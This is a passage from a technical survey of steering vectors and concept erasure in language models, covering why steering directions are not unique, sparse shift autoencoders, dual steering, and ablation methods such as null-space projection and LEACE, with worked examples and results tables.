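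Nguyen and colleagues did not steer with random vectors, so many other vectors of the same size may also make the model mention the cue. They did count changes in both directions, which partly makes up for this. On MMLU, steering with the mean difference made 29% of responses start mentioning the cue and 3% stop. If the vector merely disrupted the model, more responses should have stopped, as apparently happened on GPQA, where 22% started and 16% stopped. The vector therefore seems to push the model towards mentioning the cue on MMLU, but a random control would show how many other vectors do the same.

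*Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) compares steering vectors built from seven types of prompt. All seven types had a positive effect on average and none was clearly the best, though the vectors often pointed in different directions. The effects also varied a lot between samples and were often the opposite of what was intended. Two vectors with the same average effect could therefore be helping on different samples. An equal average effect is enough for someone who cares only about the average, but observational equivalence requires the same output on every prompt.

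### Which ambiguity matters

The algebra proves that, at least to first order, a few behavioural scores cannot single out a steering vector. Nobody has proved that the full logits on a wide range of prompts also fail to do so, and Venkatesh and Kurapath's logit measurements suggest that a random perturbation usually makes little use of any remaining freedom to change the vector without changing the logits. The empirical evidence supports the looser claim that vectors with low cosine similarity can have similar average effects on one behaviour.

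Most of this ambiguity is harmless when the vector is used only for control. A vector and its double differ only in strength, and even a large null component does no damage if it stays null for every prompt and strength in use. But a null component can mislead a researcher who wants to interpret the vector. If they list the units with the largest entries in $v$, or argue from a low cosine that two concepts are unrelated, the entries or the cosine may come largely from a component that has no effect.

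The confusion between $(1, 1, 0)$ and $(0, 1, 1)$ is more serious, because each is the true vector for a different concept. More prompts do not resolve it, since the three-unit network has the same Jacobian on every input. A second measurement does. Suppose the network also reported $h_3$. Its Jacobian would then be

$$J = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix},$$

and $(1, 1, 0)$ would change the two outputs by $(1, 0)$, while $(0, 1, 1)$ would change them by $(1, 1)$. For a language model, the corresponding step is to measure things that a change in the concept should leave alone. For example, a vector for formality and a vector for politeness may raise a formality score equally, but their effects on a blunt and informal reply should differ in other ways.

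Even then, $(7, 1, 0)$ has the same effect as $(1, 1, 0)$ on both outputs. Measuring more outputs could rule out $(7, 1, 0)$, as could checking which hidden states occur naturally. Otherwise the researcher has to assume something about the concepts, such as the statistical independence or sparsity that Venkatesh and Kurapath proposed in the first version of their paper.

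## What assumptions would make a direction unique

We can call $(1, 1, 0)$ the vector for $i + j$ because we know which digits produced each hidden state of the three-unit network. In a language model, researchers can observe the hidden states and outputs but not the values of the concepts behind them, so they must make assumptions about those concepts to identify a unique direction.

Write $m = i + j$. Every hidden state of the network is then

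$$h = m\,(1, 1, 0) + k\,(0, 1, 1).$$

We could also describe each input by its total, $s = m + k$, together with $k$. The same hidden state is then

$$h = s\,(1, 1, 0) + k\,(-1, 0, 1).$$

For the input $(2, 3, 4)$, both formulas give $(5, 9, 4)$. The digit $k$ has the same value in both, but its direction is $(0, 1, 1)$ in one and $(-1, 0, 1)$ in the other. Adding $(0, 1, 1)$ raises $k$ while keeping $m$ fixed, whereas adding $(-1, 0, 1)$ raises $k$ while keeping the total fixed, so the second change doesn't affect the output. A concept's direction therefore depends on which other concepts stay fixed, and we can't determine it without assumptions about those concepts.

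In general, let $c$ be the vector of concept values and $A$ a matrix with one column per concept, so that $h = Ac$. For any invertible matrix $L$,

$$Ac = (AL)(L^{-1}c),$$

so the columns of $AL$ explain the hidden states just as well as the columns of $A$.

The problem is worse if the concepts can combine nonlinearly. In 1999, Hyvärinen and Pajunen showed that infinitely many sets of factors can then explain the same data, even if we require the factors to be statistically independent. For example, two independent Gaussian factors with equal variance form a round cloud when plotted in a plane. Suppose we rotate every point about the centre by an angle that depends on its distance from the centre. The new coordinates are also independent Gaussians with the same variance, but each of them mixes the two original factors. In 2019, Locatello and colleagues proved a similar result for methods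 that try to learn separate factors from unlabelled data. They also trained thousands of models with such methods and found no reliable way to identify, without labels, which ones had separated the factors well.

### Independence, sparsity and a second dataset

When the mixing is linear, the directions are unique up to their order and scale if the concepts are independent and at most one is Gaussian. Independent component analysis can then find them. If the three digits are independent, $m$ and $k$ are independent but $s$ and $k$ are not, since a total of 27 is possible only if $k = 9$. This rules out the description in terms of $s$ and $k$. With two or more Gaussian concepts, the directions are not unique because rotating those concepts produces new independent ones, as in the round cloud.

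Concepts in real text are rarely independent. Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues (2025), in *Identifiable Steering via Sparse Autoencoding of Multi-Concept Shifts*, give the example of truthfulness and harmlessness, which often occur together. A method that assumes independence would look for two directions whose values are independent, and so would return the wrong directions for these two concepts.

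Another possible assumption is sparsity, meaning that most concepts are absent from most texts. If most inputs to the three-unit network had either $m = 0$ or $k = 0$, their hidden states would lie on two lines, and we could read the directions $(1, 1, 0)$ and $(0, 1, 1)$ off a plot. Many theorems about sparse recovery also require that no two directions are too similar. Concepts that often occur together can still have perpendicular directions, so the correlations between concepts that Joshi and colleagues cite don't quite show that language models violate this requirement. They have a firmer objection from O'Neill and colleagues (2025), who showed that the simple encoder of a standard sparse autoencoder can't always find the sparsest description, even when the data determine the true directions.

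A second dataset can help if it changes how much a concept varies. Suppose one batch of inputs uses all ten digits for $k$ and another uses only 0 to 4, while $m$ varies as before and is uncorrelated with $k$ in both. The variance of $k$ is 8.25 in the first batch and 2 in the second, so the covariance matrices of the hidden states differ by

$$\Sigma_1 - \Sigma_2 = 6.25\,\begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ 1 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix},$$

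which reveals the direction of $k$. This works for Gaussian concepts too. If several concepts change their variance, the method still works as long as each changes by a different factor. But the researcher has to assume that the concepts are uncorrelated within each dataset and that the model represents them in the same way in both. Newspaper and forum reviews, for example, differ in formality, length and topic, and these are probably correlated within each source.

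The first version of Venkatesh and Kurapath's paper had a proposition listing independence, sparsity, several environments and consistency across layers as conditions that make steering vectors identifiable. The latest version drops it and mentions independence, sparsity and invariance only as untested conditions. Dropping the proposition seems right, because none of these conditions shrinks the null space of the Jacobian. They help only a researcher who looks at the hidden states as well as the outputs.

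### Pairs that differ in one concept

If two inputs differ only in concept $k$, by an amount $\lambda$, their hidden states differ by $\lambda a_k$, where $a_k$ is the column of $A$ for that concept. A single pair then gives the direction up to scale. With real text, one would average the differences over many pairs to reduce noise. This gives the mean difference again, but over matched examples.

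Finding a direction from pairs of texts that differ in only one concept requires no assumption of independence or sparsity, but somebody has to write the pairs, and it is hard to change only one concept. "A brilliant film" and "a dreadful film" differ in sentiment but perhaps also in how formal or common the words are. *LLM Interpretability with Identifiable Temporal-Instantaneous Representation* (2025) tests a model of concepts on word pairs from five categories: gender, plurality, comparative, tense and negation. Within each category, the concept differences had an average correlation above 0.86. We would expect a high correlation if the pairs share a direction, but a confound present in every pair of a category would also raise it.

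### Pairs that differ in several unknown concepts

Joshi and colleagues wanted to avoid writing such pairs by hand. Their method, the sparse shift autoencoder, uses pairs that may differ in several concepts, without anyone knowing which. A post on social media and a reply to it would do. They assume that $h = Ac$ and consider only the difference between the two hidden states:

$$\delta = \tilde h - h = A(\tilde c - c) = A_V\,\delta^c_V.$$

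Here $V$ is the set of concepts that change in at least one pair, $\delta^c_V$ contains the changes in those concepts, and $A_V$ contains their columns of $A$. A language may have far more concepts than $h$ has dimensions, but concepts that never change within a pair don't contribute to the differences. The columns of $A_V$ must be linearly independent, so the number of varying concepts can't exceed the number of dimensions of $h$.

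An encoder $r$ turns each difference $\delta$ into $|V|$ numbers, and a decoder $q$ turns them back into a vector. Both are linear apart from an offset. Training minimises the reconstruction error while limiting the average number of non-zero entries, written $\lVert\cdot\rVert_0$:

$$\min_{r,\,q}\; \mathbb{E}\,\lVert \delta - q(r(\delta)) \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\,\lVert r(\delta) \rVert_0 \le \beta.$$

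The columns of the decoder then serve as steering vectors.

Without the limit on non-zero entries, and provided that the observed changes span all the varying concepts, Joshi and colleagues prove only that $q = A_V L$ for some invertible matrix $L$. The $k$-th steering vector is then

$$q_k = \sum_{j \in V} L_{jk}\, a_j,$$

which can move every concept in $V$. In the three-unit network, such a method might return $(1, 1, 0)$ and $(-1, 0, 1)$. The second vector raises $k$ by 1 but also lowers $m$ by 1.

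With the limit set to the true average number of changes, they prove that $q = A_V D P$, where $D$ only rescales the columns and $P$ only reorders them. Each vector then moves exactly one concept. The researcher still has to find out which concept it is and which way the vector points, for example by steering with it and reading the output. The proof needs two further conditions:

- For any two varying concepts, some pairs must change the first and not the second.
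- The sizes of the changes must vary continuously, so that they don't cancel by coincidence.

Suppose sentiment and topic always change together, by amounts $s$ and $t$, so that every pair of film reviews gives $\delta = s\,a_{\text{sent}} + t\,a_{\text{topic}}$. The true description of each difference has two non-zero entries. But a description using $a_{\text{sent}} + a_{\text{topic}}$ and $a_{\text{sent}} - a_{\text{topic}}$ also has at most two, so we can't identify the true directions by choosing the sparsest description.

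Pairs that differ only in sentiment fix $a_{\text{sent}}$, because no other direction describes them with a single entry. They don't determine the topic direction, since $a_{\text{sent}} + a_{\text{topic}}$ still works as well as $a_{\text{topic}}$. Adding pairs that differ only in topic fixes that direction too. For example, if a third of the pairs change both concepts, a third change only sentiment and a third change only topic, the true directions need $4/3$ entries per pair on average, while $a_{\text{sent}}$ and $a_{\text{sent}} + a_{\text{topic}}$ need $5/3$.

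The second condition is also needed, because if $s$ and $t$ were always equal, $a_{\text{sent}} + a_{\text{topic}}$ would describe every double change with one entry, and the wrong pair of directions would also need only $4/3$ entries on average. Most of the concepts in the experiments are yes-or-no concepts, which come close to this case. In practice, however, training limits the sum of the entries' absolute values instead of their number, and this sum is still smaller for the true directions if they are perpendicular.

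### How well the sparse shift autoencoder works

In their main experiments, Joshi and colleagues tested whether training runs from different random starting points found the same directions in the last hidden states of Llama-3.1-8B. To compute the mean correlation coefficient, they matched the units of two runs as well as possible and averaged the absolute correlations. The coefficient is 1 if the runs agree up to order and scale. The table compares the sparse method with the same autoencoder without the sparsity limit. For the last two columns, they first multiplied all hidden states by a dense invertible matrix, which mixes the concepts further.

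| What differs within pairs | Varying concepts | Sparse | Not sparse | Sparse, mixed | Not sparse, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English or French | 1 | 0.995 | 0.985 | 0.990 | 0.877 |
| Gender | 1 | 0.993 | 0.961 | 0.991 | 0.884 |
| Gender, language or both | 2 | 0.991 | 0.936 | 0.990 | 0.796 |
| English to French or to German | 2 | 0.991 | 0.928 | 0.990 | 0.630 |
| Shape, colour and object | 135 | 0.906 | 0.661 | 0.900 | 0.546 |
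| True or false answer | 1 | 0.952 | 0.885 | 0.932 | 0.751 |

On the original hidden states, the advantage is largest with 135 concepts, as the theory would suggest. After the mixing, it is about equally large for the change from English to French or German. But the sparse method also does better when only one concept varies. $L$ is then a single number, so there are no other concepts to mix in, and the advantage must have another cause, such as noise or the training procedure. So we can't attribute the whole advantage in the other rows to identifiability.

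Agreement between runs doesn't show that the directions are correct, since all runs could make the same mistake. Joshi and colleagues therefore steered held-out examples and compared the result with the hidden state of a text that differed from the original only in the intended concept. Decoders with higher agreement between runs tended to get closer to that hidden state.

The method requires knowing how many concepts vary. When the encoder had more units than there were varying concepts, agreement between runs fell from 0.93–0.99 to 0.69–0.76. But the steering vectors from these larger encoders came closer to their targets, so agreement between runs does not reliably predict how well the vectors steer.

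The results for real behaviours are weaker. In Pythia, another language model, the sparse method scored 0.71 on the correlated language changes, while four ordinary sparse autoencoders scored between 0.52 and 0.70. But it scored only 0.43 for sycophancy, compared with 0.98 for a linear probe, and 0.48 for refusal, compared with 0.57 for the probe.

A few samples of generated text illustrate how to check whether a vector changes only one concept. Joshi and colleagues trained the method on biographies, steered Gemma-2-2B from male towards female, and had the model continue "The CEO of the tech startup announced". None of the three unsteered continuations mentioned the CEO's gender or departure. With steering, 11 of 12 continuations were about a woman, but in nine of the 12 the CEO was also resigning, retiring or otherwise leaving. The vector might carry something besides gender. It might also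 carry only gender, with the resignations appearing because the model associates female CEOs with resigning or because "resignation" is a likely word after "announced her". To distinguish these explanations, one could give the unsteered model the same sentence with "her" added and count the resignations.

### What next-token training already fixes

A language model's training also constrains its hidden states, at least in the last layer. There the model gives each token $y$ an output vector $\gamma_y$ and computes

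$$p(y \mid h) = \exp\big(h^\top \gamma_y - \psi(h)\big),$$

where $\psi(h)$ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose a second model, with hidden states $h'$ and output vectors $\gamma'_y$, gives exactly the same probabilities for every text. Comparing the log-probabilities of two tokens removes $\psi$:

$$h^\top(\gamma_y - \gamma_{y_0}) = h'^\top(\gamma'_y - \gamma'_{y_0}).$$

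Now take as many such comparisons as $h$ has dimensions, and put the differences of output vectors into the columns of $G$ and $G'$. Then $G^\top h = G'^\top h'$, so if both matrices are invertible,

$$h' = Bh, \qquad B = (G'^\top)^{-1} G^\top.$$

The matrix $B$ is the same for every text. Roeder, Metz and Kingma proved this in 2021 and called it linear identifiability. Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *All or None*, removed the need for invertible matrices. They also studied linear properties, such as whether the step from "easy" to "easiest" is parallel to the step from "lucky" to "luckiest". They proved that, under suitable conditions, such properties hold either in all models with the same output probabilities or in none of them.

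This result could explain why researchers find linear structure in so many models, although two real models never have exactly the same probabilities. The result doesn't make a concept's direction unique, because $B$ can be any invertible matrix, just like $L$. $B$ keeps parallel vectors parallel but can change other angles. With $B = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$, the perpendicular vectors $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ become $(1, 0)$ and $(1, 1)$, whose cosine is 0.71. The result also applies only to the last hidden state, whereas researchers mostly steer in earlier layers.

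### From a reading direction to a steering direction

Park, Choe and Veitch (2024) proposed the causal inner product as a better way to measure angles when cosines depend on an arbitrary $B$. They start from word pairs such as "king" and "queen". The difference $w = \gamma_{\text{queen}} - \gamma_{\text{king}}$ is a probe for gender in the last layer, because $h^\top w$ is exactly the log-odds of "queen" over "king". A good steering vector $v$ should raise these log-odds without changing any concept that can vary independently of gender, such as language. If $u$ is the probe for language, $v$ must satisfy $v^\top w > 0$ and $v^\top u = 0$.

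Suppose $w = (1, 0)$ and $u = (1, 1)$. Adding $w$ to the hidden state raises both scores by 1. Adding $(1, -1)$ raises the gender score by 1 and leaves the language score unchanged. Park, Choe and Veitch look for a matrix $M$ that makes all such pairs of concepts perpendicular, in the sense that $w^\top M u = 0$. The steering vector is then $v = Mw$. In the example,

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ -1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad Mw = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ -1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

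The estimate of $M$ is the inverse covariance of the output vectors over the whole vocabulary. The justification assumes that concepts such as gender and language are independent of each other in a word drawn at random from the vocabulary.

The formula of Haufe and colleagues also turns a probe into a displacement, but it multiplies the probe by the covariance of the hidden states. The resulting displacement describes how the states vary with the score, while $Mw$ is designed to change the output in one respect only. The two displacements point in the same direction for every probe only if the covariance is proportional to $M$.

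Park, Nief and colleagues (2026), in *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, take this further by letting the steering direction depend on the text. Because a probe is a scoring rule and not a displacement, they don't add it to the hidden state but to the average output vector, weighted by the model's current probabilities:

$$\phi(h) = \nabla\psi(h) = \mathbb{E}[\gamma \mid h].$$

Starting from $h_0$, their method, called dual steering, finds the hidden state $h$ for which

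$$\phi(h) = \phi(h_0) + t\,w.$$

To see where this comes from, suppose we want to raise the probe's score to some value $c$ while changing the output probabilities as little as possible. We then minimise

$$\mathrm{KL}(p_{h_0} \,\|\, p_h) = \psi(h) - \psi(h_0) - \phi(h_0)^\top (h - h_0)$$

over all $h$ with $w^\top h = c$. The gradient of this expression is $\phi(h) - \phi(h_0)$, and at the minimum it must be a multiple of $w$. For small changes, this gives

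$$h - h_0 \approx t\,\mathrm{Cov}(\gamma \mid h_0)^{-1} w,$$

if the covariance is invertible. So the formula resembles the causal inner product, but it weights tokens by how likely they are in the current text.

Park and colleagues also prove that dual steering changes unrelated choices as little as possible if the output probabilities split cleanly into a part for the concept and a part for everything else. After "He is my", for example, steering from male to female should move probability from "father" to "mother" and leave the probability of "friend" unchanged. In Gemma-3-4B, they steered from a plain verb to its third-person form. Adding the probe directly gave much of the probability to the unrelated word "to" along the way, while dual steering moved it from "maintain" and "operate" to "maintains" and "operates".

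The proof assumes a correct probe, and Park and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear in general how to find one. If many probes are equally accurate, as in the three-unit network, each may lead to a different steering direction. Even for a single probe, the direction changes from text to text, so the concept may have no single direction.

### An argument that steering effects are unpredictable

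In *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) object that the causal inner product can't separate all concepts. Under any inner product, at most $d$ directions can be mutually perpendicular in $d$ dimensions, and a language may have more than $d$ concepts. They conclude that some interference between concepts is unavoidable and try to work out how it affects steering.

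For a given text, let $v_d$ be the difference between a hidden state that expresses the target concept and the original one. Gao and colleagues assume that $v_d$ is a sum of contributions from many concepts:

$$v_d = \sum_i \alpha_i a_i.$$

In this hypothesis, the direction of $v_d$ is the axis of a cylinder. A steering vector usually has one component along the axis and another pointing away from it. The component pointing away is hypothesized to help the target concept appear if that component falls into a "sensitive sector", and to hinder or delay the concept otherwise.

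If there are more concepts than dimensions, different sets of $\alpha_i$ give the same $v_d$. Suppose we add a third concept, with direction $(1, 0, -1)$, to the three-unit network. A shift by $(1, 0, -1)$ could mean that this concept rose by 1, or that $m$ rose by 1 and $k$ fell by 1. Gao and colleagues use this ambiguity to prove that we can't reliably predict the sector from $v_d$ and the steering vector, so we can't reliably predict whether the part away from the axis helps or hinders.

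The ambiguity goes away if only a few concepts change at a time and their directions are known and distinct enough. This is the sparsity assumption again. The theorem also leaves out information that researchers have. The output depends on the hidden state, the steering vector and the later layers, not on how we divide $v_d$ into concepts. A researcher can compute the gradient $g$ for a given text and predict the sign of a small steering effect from $g^\top v$, or run the steered model. So the effect is observable, although Gao and colleagues call it "fundamentally unobservable".

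There is also a problem with the proof. It compares the target concept's contribution away from the axis with the combined contribution of all the others, and supposes that either could be larger. But the contributions add up to $v_d$, which has no part away from the axis. If $p_i$ is the part of $\alpha_i a_i$ at right angles to the axis and $c$ is the target concept, then

$$p_c + \sum_{i \ne c} p_i = 0.$$

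The target's part and the combined part of the others are therefore always equal in length and opposite in direction. Gao and colleagues derive this equation, and it still holds after they project everything onto a plane. By their definition, the effect of a deviation $u$ in that plane then has the same sign as $p_c^\top u$. Someone who knew the target concept's direction and that $\alpha_c$ was positive could predict that sign. The remaining uncertainty comes from not knowing the concept's direction.

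The experiments on 100 concepts in Gemma-2B-IT and LLaMA2-7B-Chat show that the part away from the axis matters. In the main example, a layer of Gemma, shrinking this part made the concept appear only at higher steering strengths but also made the output less likely to break down. The evidence for the cylinder is weaker. To find its axis, Gao and colleagues optimised steering vectors of different lengths, but they started each one at a multiple of $v_d$, so the vectors probably vary mostly along $v_d$. The first-order formula also predicts sectors that help and sectors that hinder, since $g^\top u$ is positive on one side of a plane and negative on the other.

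They also tested whether texts with similar $v_d$ respond to steering at similar strengths, and found almost no correlation ($-0.034$). This fits their claim that $v_d$ doesn't determine the outcome, but such a low correlation would also be unsurprising if the gradient $g$ differed from text to text.

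## Removing a direction to test whether the model needs it

Steering can't show whether a model relies on a direction when it runs without intervention. The most direct test is to delete the direction and see whether the model's behavior changes.

The researcher fits the direction and chooses the layer on one set of examples, then runs the model with and without the direction on a separate set and compares the behaviour. Almost any damage to the hidden states can make a network perform worse, so the researcher also removes random directions and directions that came from the same procedure but failed validation. A drop in performance counts as evidence that the model needs the direction only if it is clearly larger than the drops from these controls.

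### What each kind of removal guarantees

Ablation amounts to multiplying the hidden state by a matrix:

$$\tilde h = Ph, \qquad P = I - \frac{w w^\top}{\lVert w\rVert^2}.$$

Because $w^\top P = 0$, the probe $w$ now gives every input the same score, but other probes may still recover the same quantity. For example, projecting $w_0 = (1, 0, 0)$ out of the three-unit network's state $(5, 9, 4)$ leaves $(0, 9, 4)$, and $h_2 - h_3$ still gives $i + j = 5$.

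Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, deal with this by repeating the step. Their method, iterative null-space projection, trains a linear probe $W_0$, projects the states onto its null space (the vectors to which it gives a score of zero), trains a new probe $W_1$ on the result, and continues until a new probe does no better than always guessing the most common class:

$$P = P_{N(W_m)} \cdots P_{N(W_1)}\, P_{N(W_0)}.$$

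Repeatedly removing directions blocks linear probes but not nonlinear ones. When Ravfogel and colleagues removed gender from word vectors in 35 rounds, the accuracy of a linear probe fell from 100% to 49.3%, but a small neural network still recovered gender with 85.0% accuracy. The later layers of a language model are also nonlinear, so they might recover the removed information too.

Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) proved in *LEACE* that linear probes cannot achieve a lower expected loss than a constant guess, for any convex loss, exactly when all classes have the same average hidden state. For a yes-or-no concept, projecting out the difference between the two class means is therefore enough. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) had already found that one such projection blocks linear probes about as well as 35 rounds of the iterative method.

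Many linear maps make the class averages equal. LEACE is the one that changes the hidden states least, measured by the average squared distance:

$$r(h) = h - Q^{+}\, \Pi\, Q\,(h - \mu).$$

Here $\mu$ is the average state, $Q$ rescales the states so that they vary equally in all directions, $\Pi$ projects onto the directions that covary with the concept after this rescaling, and $Q^+$ undoes the rescaling. For a single yes-or-no concept, the formula simplifies to

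$$r(h) = h - a\, w^\top (h - \mu), \qquad w^\top a = 1,$$

where $w$ points along the Fisher discriminant and $a$ along the mean difference. LEACE thus measures the concept with the best linear probe and removes it along the pattern, whereas ordinary ablation uses one direction for both jobs.

The difference matters in the three-unit network. The table shows four ways of removing $i + j$, assuming that the digits are independent. Since $i + j$ is a number rather than a class, LEACE uses the covariance between $i + j$ and the states instead of the mean difference.

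| Removal | New state for $(2, 3, 4)$ | Output | Output in general |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project out $w_0 = (1, 0, 0)$ | $(0, 9, 4)$ | 9 | $i + j + k$ |
| Project out $(2/3, 1/3, -1/3)$ | $(0, 6.5, 6.5)$ | 6.5 | $(i + j)/2 + k$ |
| Project out $(1, 1, 0)$ | $(-2, 2, 4)$ | 2 | $k/2$ |
| LEACE | $(9, 13, 4)$ | 13 | $9 + k$ |

Only LEACE replaces $i + j$ with its average of 9 and leaves $k$ alone, which is the desired result. It measures $i + j$ with the probe $(2/3, 1/3, -1/3)$ but subtracts a multiple of $(1, 1, 0)$. Projecting out $(1, 1, 0)$ also removes $i + j$ completely, but it halves the contribution of $k$.

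### Amnesic probing

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) used iterative null-space projection to test which grammatical properties BERT needs to predict words. In their main experiment, they removed each property from the 768-dimensional last hidden state and passed the result to the output step. Before any removal, BERT predicted 94% of the words correctly, an easy task because the words were visible in the input. As a control, they removed an equal number of random directions.

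| Property | Probe accuracy (majority class) | Directions removed | Word accuracy after removal | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 (11.4) | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Fine part of speech | 89.5 (13.2) | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Coarse part of speech | 92.3 (31.8) | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Named entity | 93.5 (86.1) | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 (59.3) | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
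| End of a phrase | 83.1 (58.5) | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

A probe can predict whether a word starts a phrase with accuracy well above the majority rate, yet removing this information did no harm. Across the six properties, the rank correlation between probe accuracy and the effect of removal was close to zero ($p = 0.87$). Six properties are too few to show that accuracy and effect are unrelated, since even a correlation of 0.8 would not have been significant. But the two phrase properties are enough to show that a property can be easy to decode and unnecessary at that layer. It may still matter at other layers. When Elazar and colleagues hid the words to be predicted, removing the phrase-start information did the most damage in the middle layers.

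A second control tests whether the removal took out more than the property. Elazar and colleagues gave the correct labels back to the model and retrained the output step. Accuracy rose to 97.3% for coarse parts of speech but only to 73.8% for grammatical relations, so removing grammatical relations must have destroyed other information too. A full recovery is harder to interpret. The 97.3% is higher than the original accuracy, so the labels and retraining added something the model didn't have before. Elazar and colleagues acknowledge that this addition could make up for unrelated damage.

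Removing 738 of 768 directions leaves little of the hidden state, whichever directions are removed. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeats three of the tests with less destructive methods. The table gives BERT's word accuracy after each removal, with the random control in brackets.

| Property | Iterative null-space projection | Mean projection | LEACE |
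|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 8.7 (4.7) | 79.5 (94.0) | 86.8 (93.7) |
| Fine part of speech | 14.6 (4.9) | 65.4 (93.9) | 71.0 (94.0) |
| Coarse part of speech | 73.0 (90.2) | 86.9 (94.1) | 90.2 (94.0) |

With iterative null-space projection, removing random directions did more damage than removing the targeted ones in two of the three cases, so the large drops in those cases are not evidence that the model uses those properties. Mean projection and LEACE remove only 12 to 45 directions. With these methods, removing each property still did more damage than its control, but by a much smaller margin than the original figures suggested. For fine parts of speech, the drop was 23 points with LEACE, down from about 80.

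Even this comparison favours the targeted removal, because 45 random directions usually contain less of the hidden state than 45 directions between class averages. In a version of the experiment with hidden words, the average cosine between the states before and after removal was 0.86 when LEACE removed fine-grained parts of speech and 0.97 when random directions were removed. A fairer control would change the states by the same amount as the targeted removal does. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) describes such controls for a vision model. They keep the size of the ablation but destroy its relation to what the block computed.

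Belrose and colleagues used LEACE to erase part-of-speech information at every layer of larger models. In LLaMA 7B, the prediction loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while erasing random subspaces left it at 0.69. In Pythia 12B, it rose from 0.62 to 3.20. A predictor that uses only token frequencies would have a loss of 2.66, so the missing part-of-speech information can't account for all of the damage in Pythia. The effect also depends on the erasure method. An older method that doesn't adjust for correlations between dimensions raised LLaMA 7B's loss to 3.24, almost twice the loss with LEACE.

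### When removal does harm for the wrong reason

In the three-unit network, the perfect probe for $i + j$ with the smallest weights is $(2/3, 1/3, -1/3)$. Its largest weight is on $h_1$, which does not affect the output, but projecting it out changes the output for $(2, 3, 4)$ from 9 to 6.5. This happens only because the probe also has a weight of $1/3$ on $h_2$, so the change does not show that the network reads $i + j$ along this direction. Projecting out $w_0$, another perfect probe for $i + j$, leaves the output unchanged.

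Further rounds of null-space projection make this worse. After the removal of $(2/3, 1/3, -1/3)$, every state is a multiple of $(0, 1, 1)$, and its size, $(i + j)/2 + k$, still has a correlation of 0.58 with $i + j$. A new probe therefore predicts $i + j$ better than chance. Projecting out that probe's direction makes the hidden state zero for every input, which removes $k$ along with $i + j$.

Correlated features lead to the same trouble in trained networks, because a probe for a concept often gives weight to features that merely accompany it. Suppose that the first of two coordinates carries the concept and the second carries the task, and that the probe has settled on $(1, 1)$. Projecting this out turns a state $(a, b)$ into

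$$\left(\frac{a - b}{2},\; \frac{b - a}{2}\right).$$

A task classifier that reads only the second coordinate does not use the concept before the projection. Afterward, its input is $(b - a)/2$, which depends on the concept. For the state $(3, 1)$, the projection changes this input from 1 to $-1$ and flips the classifier's answer.

Kumar and colleagues proved that null-space projection can mix features in this way, and that enough rounds can completely destroy the task's features. They tested this on classifiers that had no reason to use the removed concept, so a sound test should find that removing it does no harm. In the task of spotting contradictions, removing the negation concept reduced accuracy to chance whenever negation and contradiction were correlated in the removal data. In the artificial task with number words and sentence length, accuracy fell to chance even without a correlation,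 though more slowly.

Stopping early did not solve the problem. With labels that agreed 80% of the time, the artificial-task classifier's accuracy began to drop after about seven rounds. By then, the projection had made the classifier depend on sentence length, which it had previously ignored. Changing the length of a sentence now changed the predicted probability by about 25%, more than before the removal.

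Random directions are a poor control for this error because, unlike a contaminated probe, they rarely overlap much with the task's features. Kumar and colleagues instead recommend applying the removal method to a classifier known not to use the concept.

A better eraser can't fully solve the problem either. If $k$ tends to rise half as much as $i + j$, LEACE subtracts multiples of $(1, 1.5, 0.5)$. The state for $(2, 3, 4)$ becomes $(9, 15, 6)$, so removing $i + j$ also changes $k$ from 4 to 6.

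He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, prove a general version of this. Let $z$ be a yes-or-no concept and $y$ a yes-or-no task label. Suppose that after the erasure no linear probe can read $z$ among examples with the same $y$. The average state then depends only on $y$, so we can write it as $m_1$ or $m_0$, and the averages for the two values of $z$ differ by

$$\mathbb{E}[h \mid z = 1] - \mathbb{E}[h \mid z = 0] = \beta\,(m_1 - m_0), \qquad \beta = \Pr(y = 1 \mid z = 1) - \Pr(y = 1 \mid z = 0).$$

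To hide $z$ from linear probes over the whole dataset, this difference must be zero. If $\beta$ isn't zero, $m_1$ and $m_0$ must be equal, so no linear probe can predict the task label either. For example, if comedies get more positive reviews than horror films, erasing genre from the whole dataset must either erase sentiment too or leave genre predictable among reviews with the same sentiment. A drop in sentiment accuracy would then not be evidence that the model uses genre to predict sentiment.

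He and colleagues propose erasing the concept only within each task class. In chest X-rays, where patients with a collapsed lung often have a chest tube, this recovered most of the diagnostic accuracy that a linear classifier had lost when LEACE erased the tube concept. They also note that LEACE's guarantee holds only for the examples it was fitted to, so a researcher should use a fresh probe to check that the concept is gone from new ones.

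The value that replaces the concept matters as well. Ordinary ablation sets the component along $w$ to zero, which may lie far outside its normal range. If a component usually lies between 40 and 60, zero is not a neutral value. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) compares zero with the dataset average for several directions and finds that they amount to different doses of the same intervention, some of them outside the range that the model normally produces. Setting the component to its average is usually the milder choice:

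$$\tilde h = h - \frac{w^\top(h - \mu)}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w.$$

### When removal does no harm although the model uses the concept

A model may store the same information twice. Suppose a network takes inputs $(i, j, k)$, has two units, $u_1$ and $u_2$, that both equal $i + j$, and returns $\max(u_1, u_2) + k$. For $(2, 3, 4)$ the output is 9. Setting either unit to zero leaves the output at 9, so ablating each one separately would suggest that the network needs neither. But setting both to zero lowers the output to 4.

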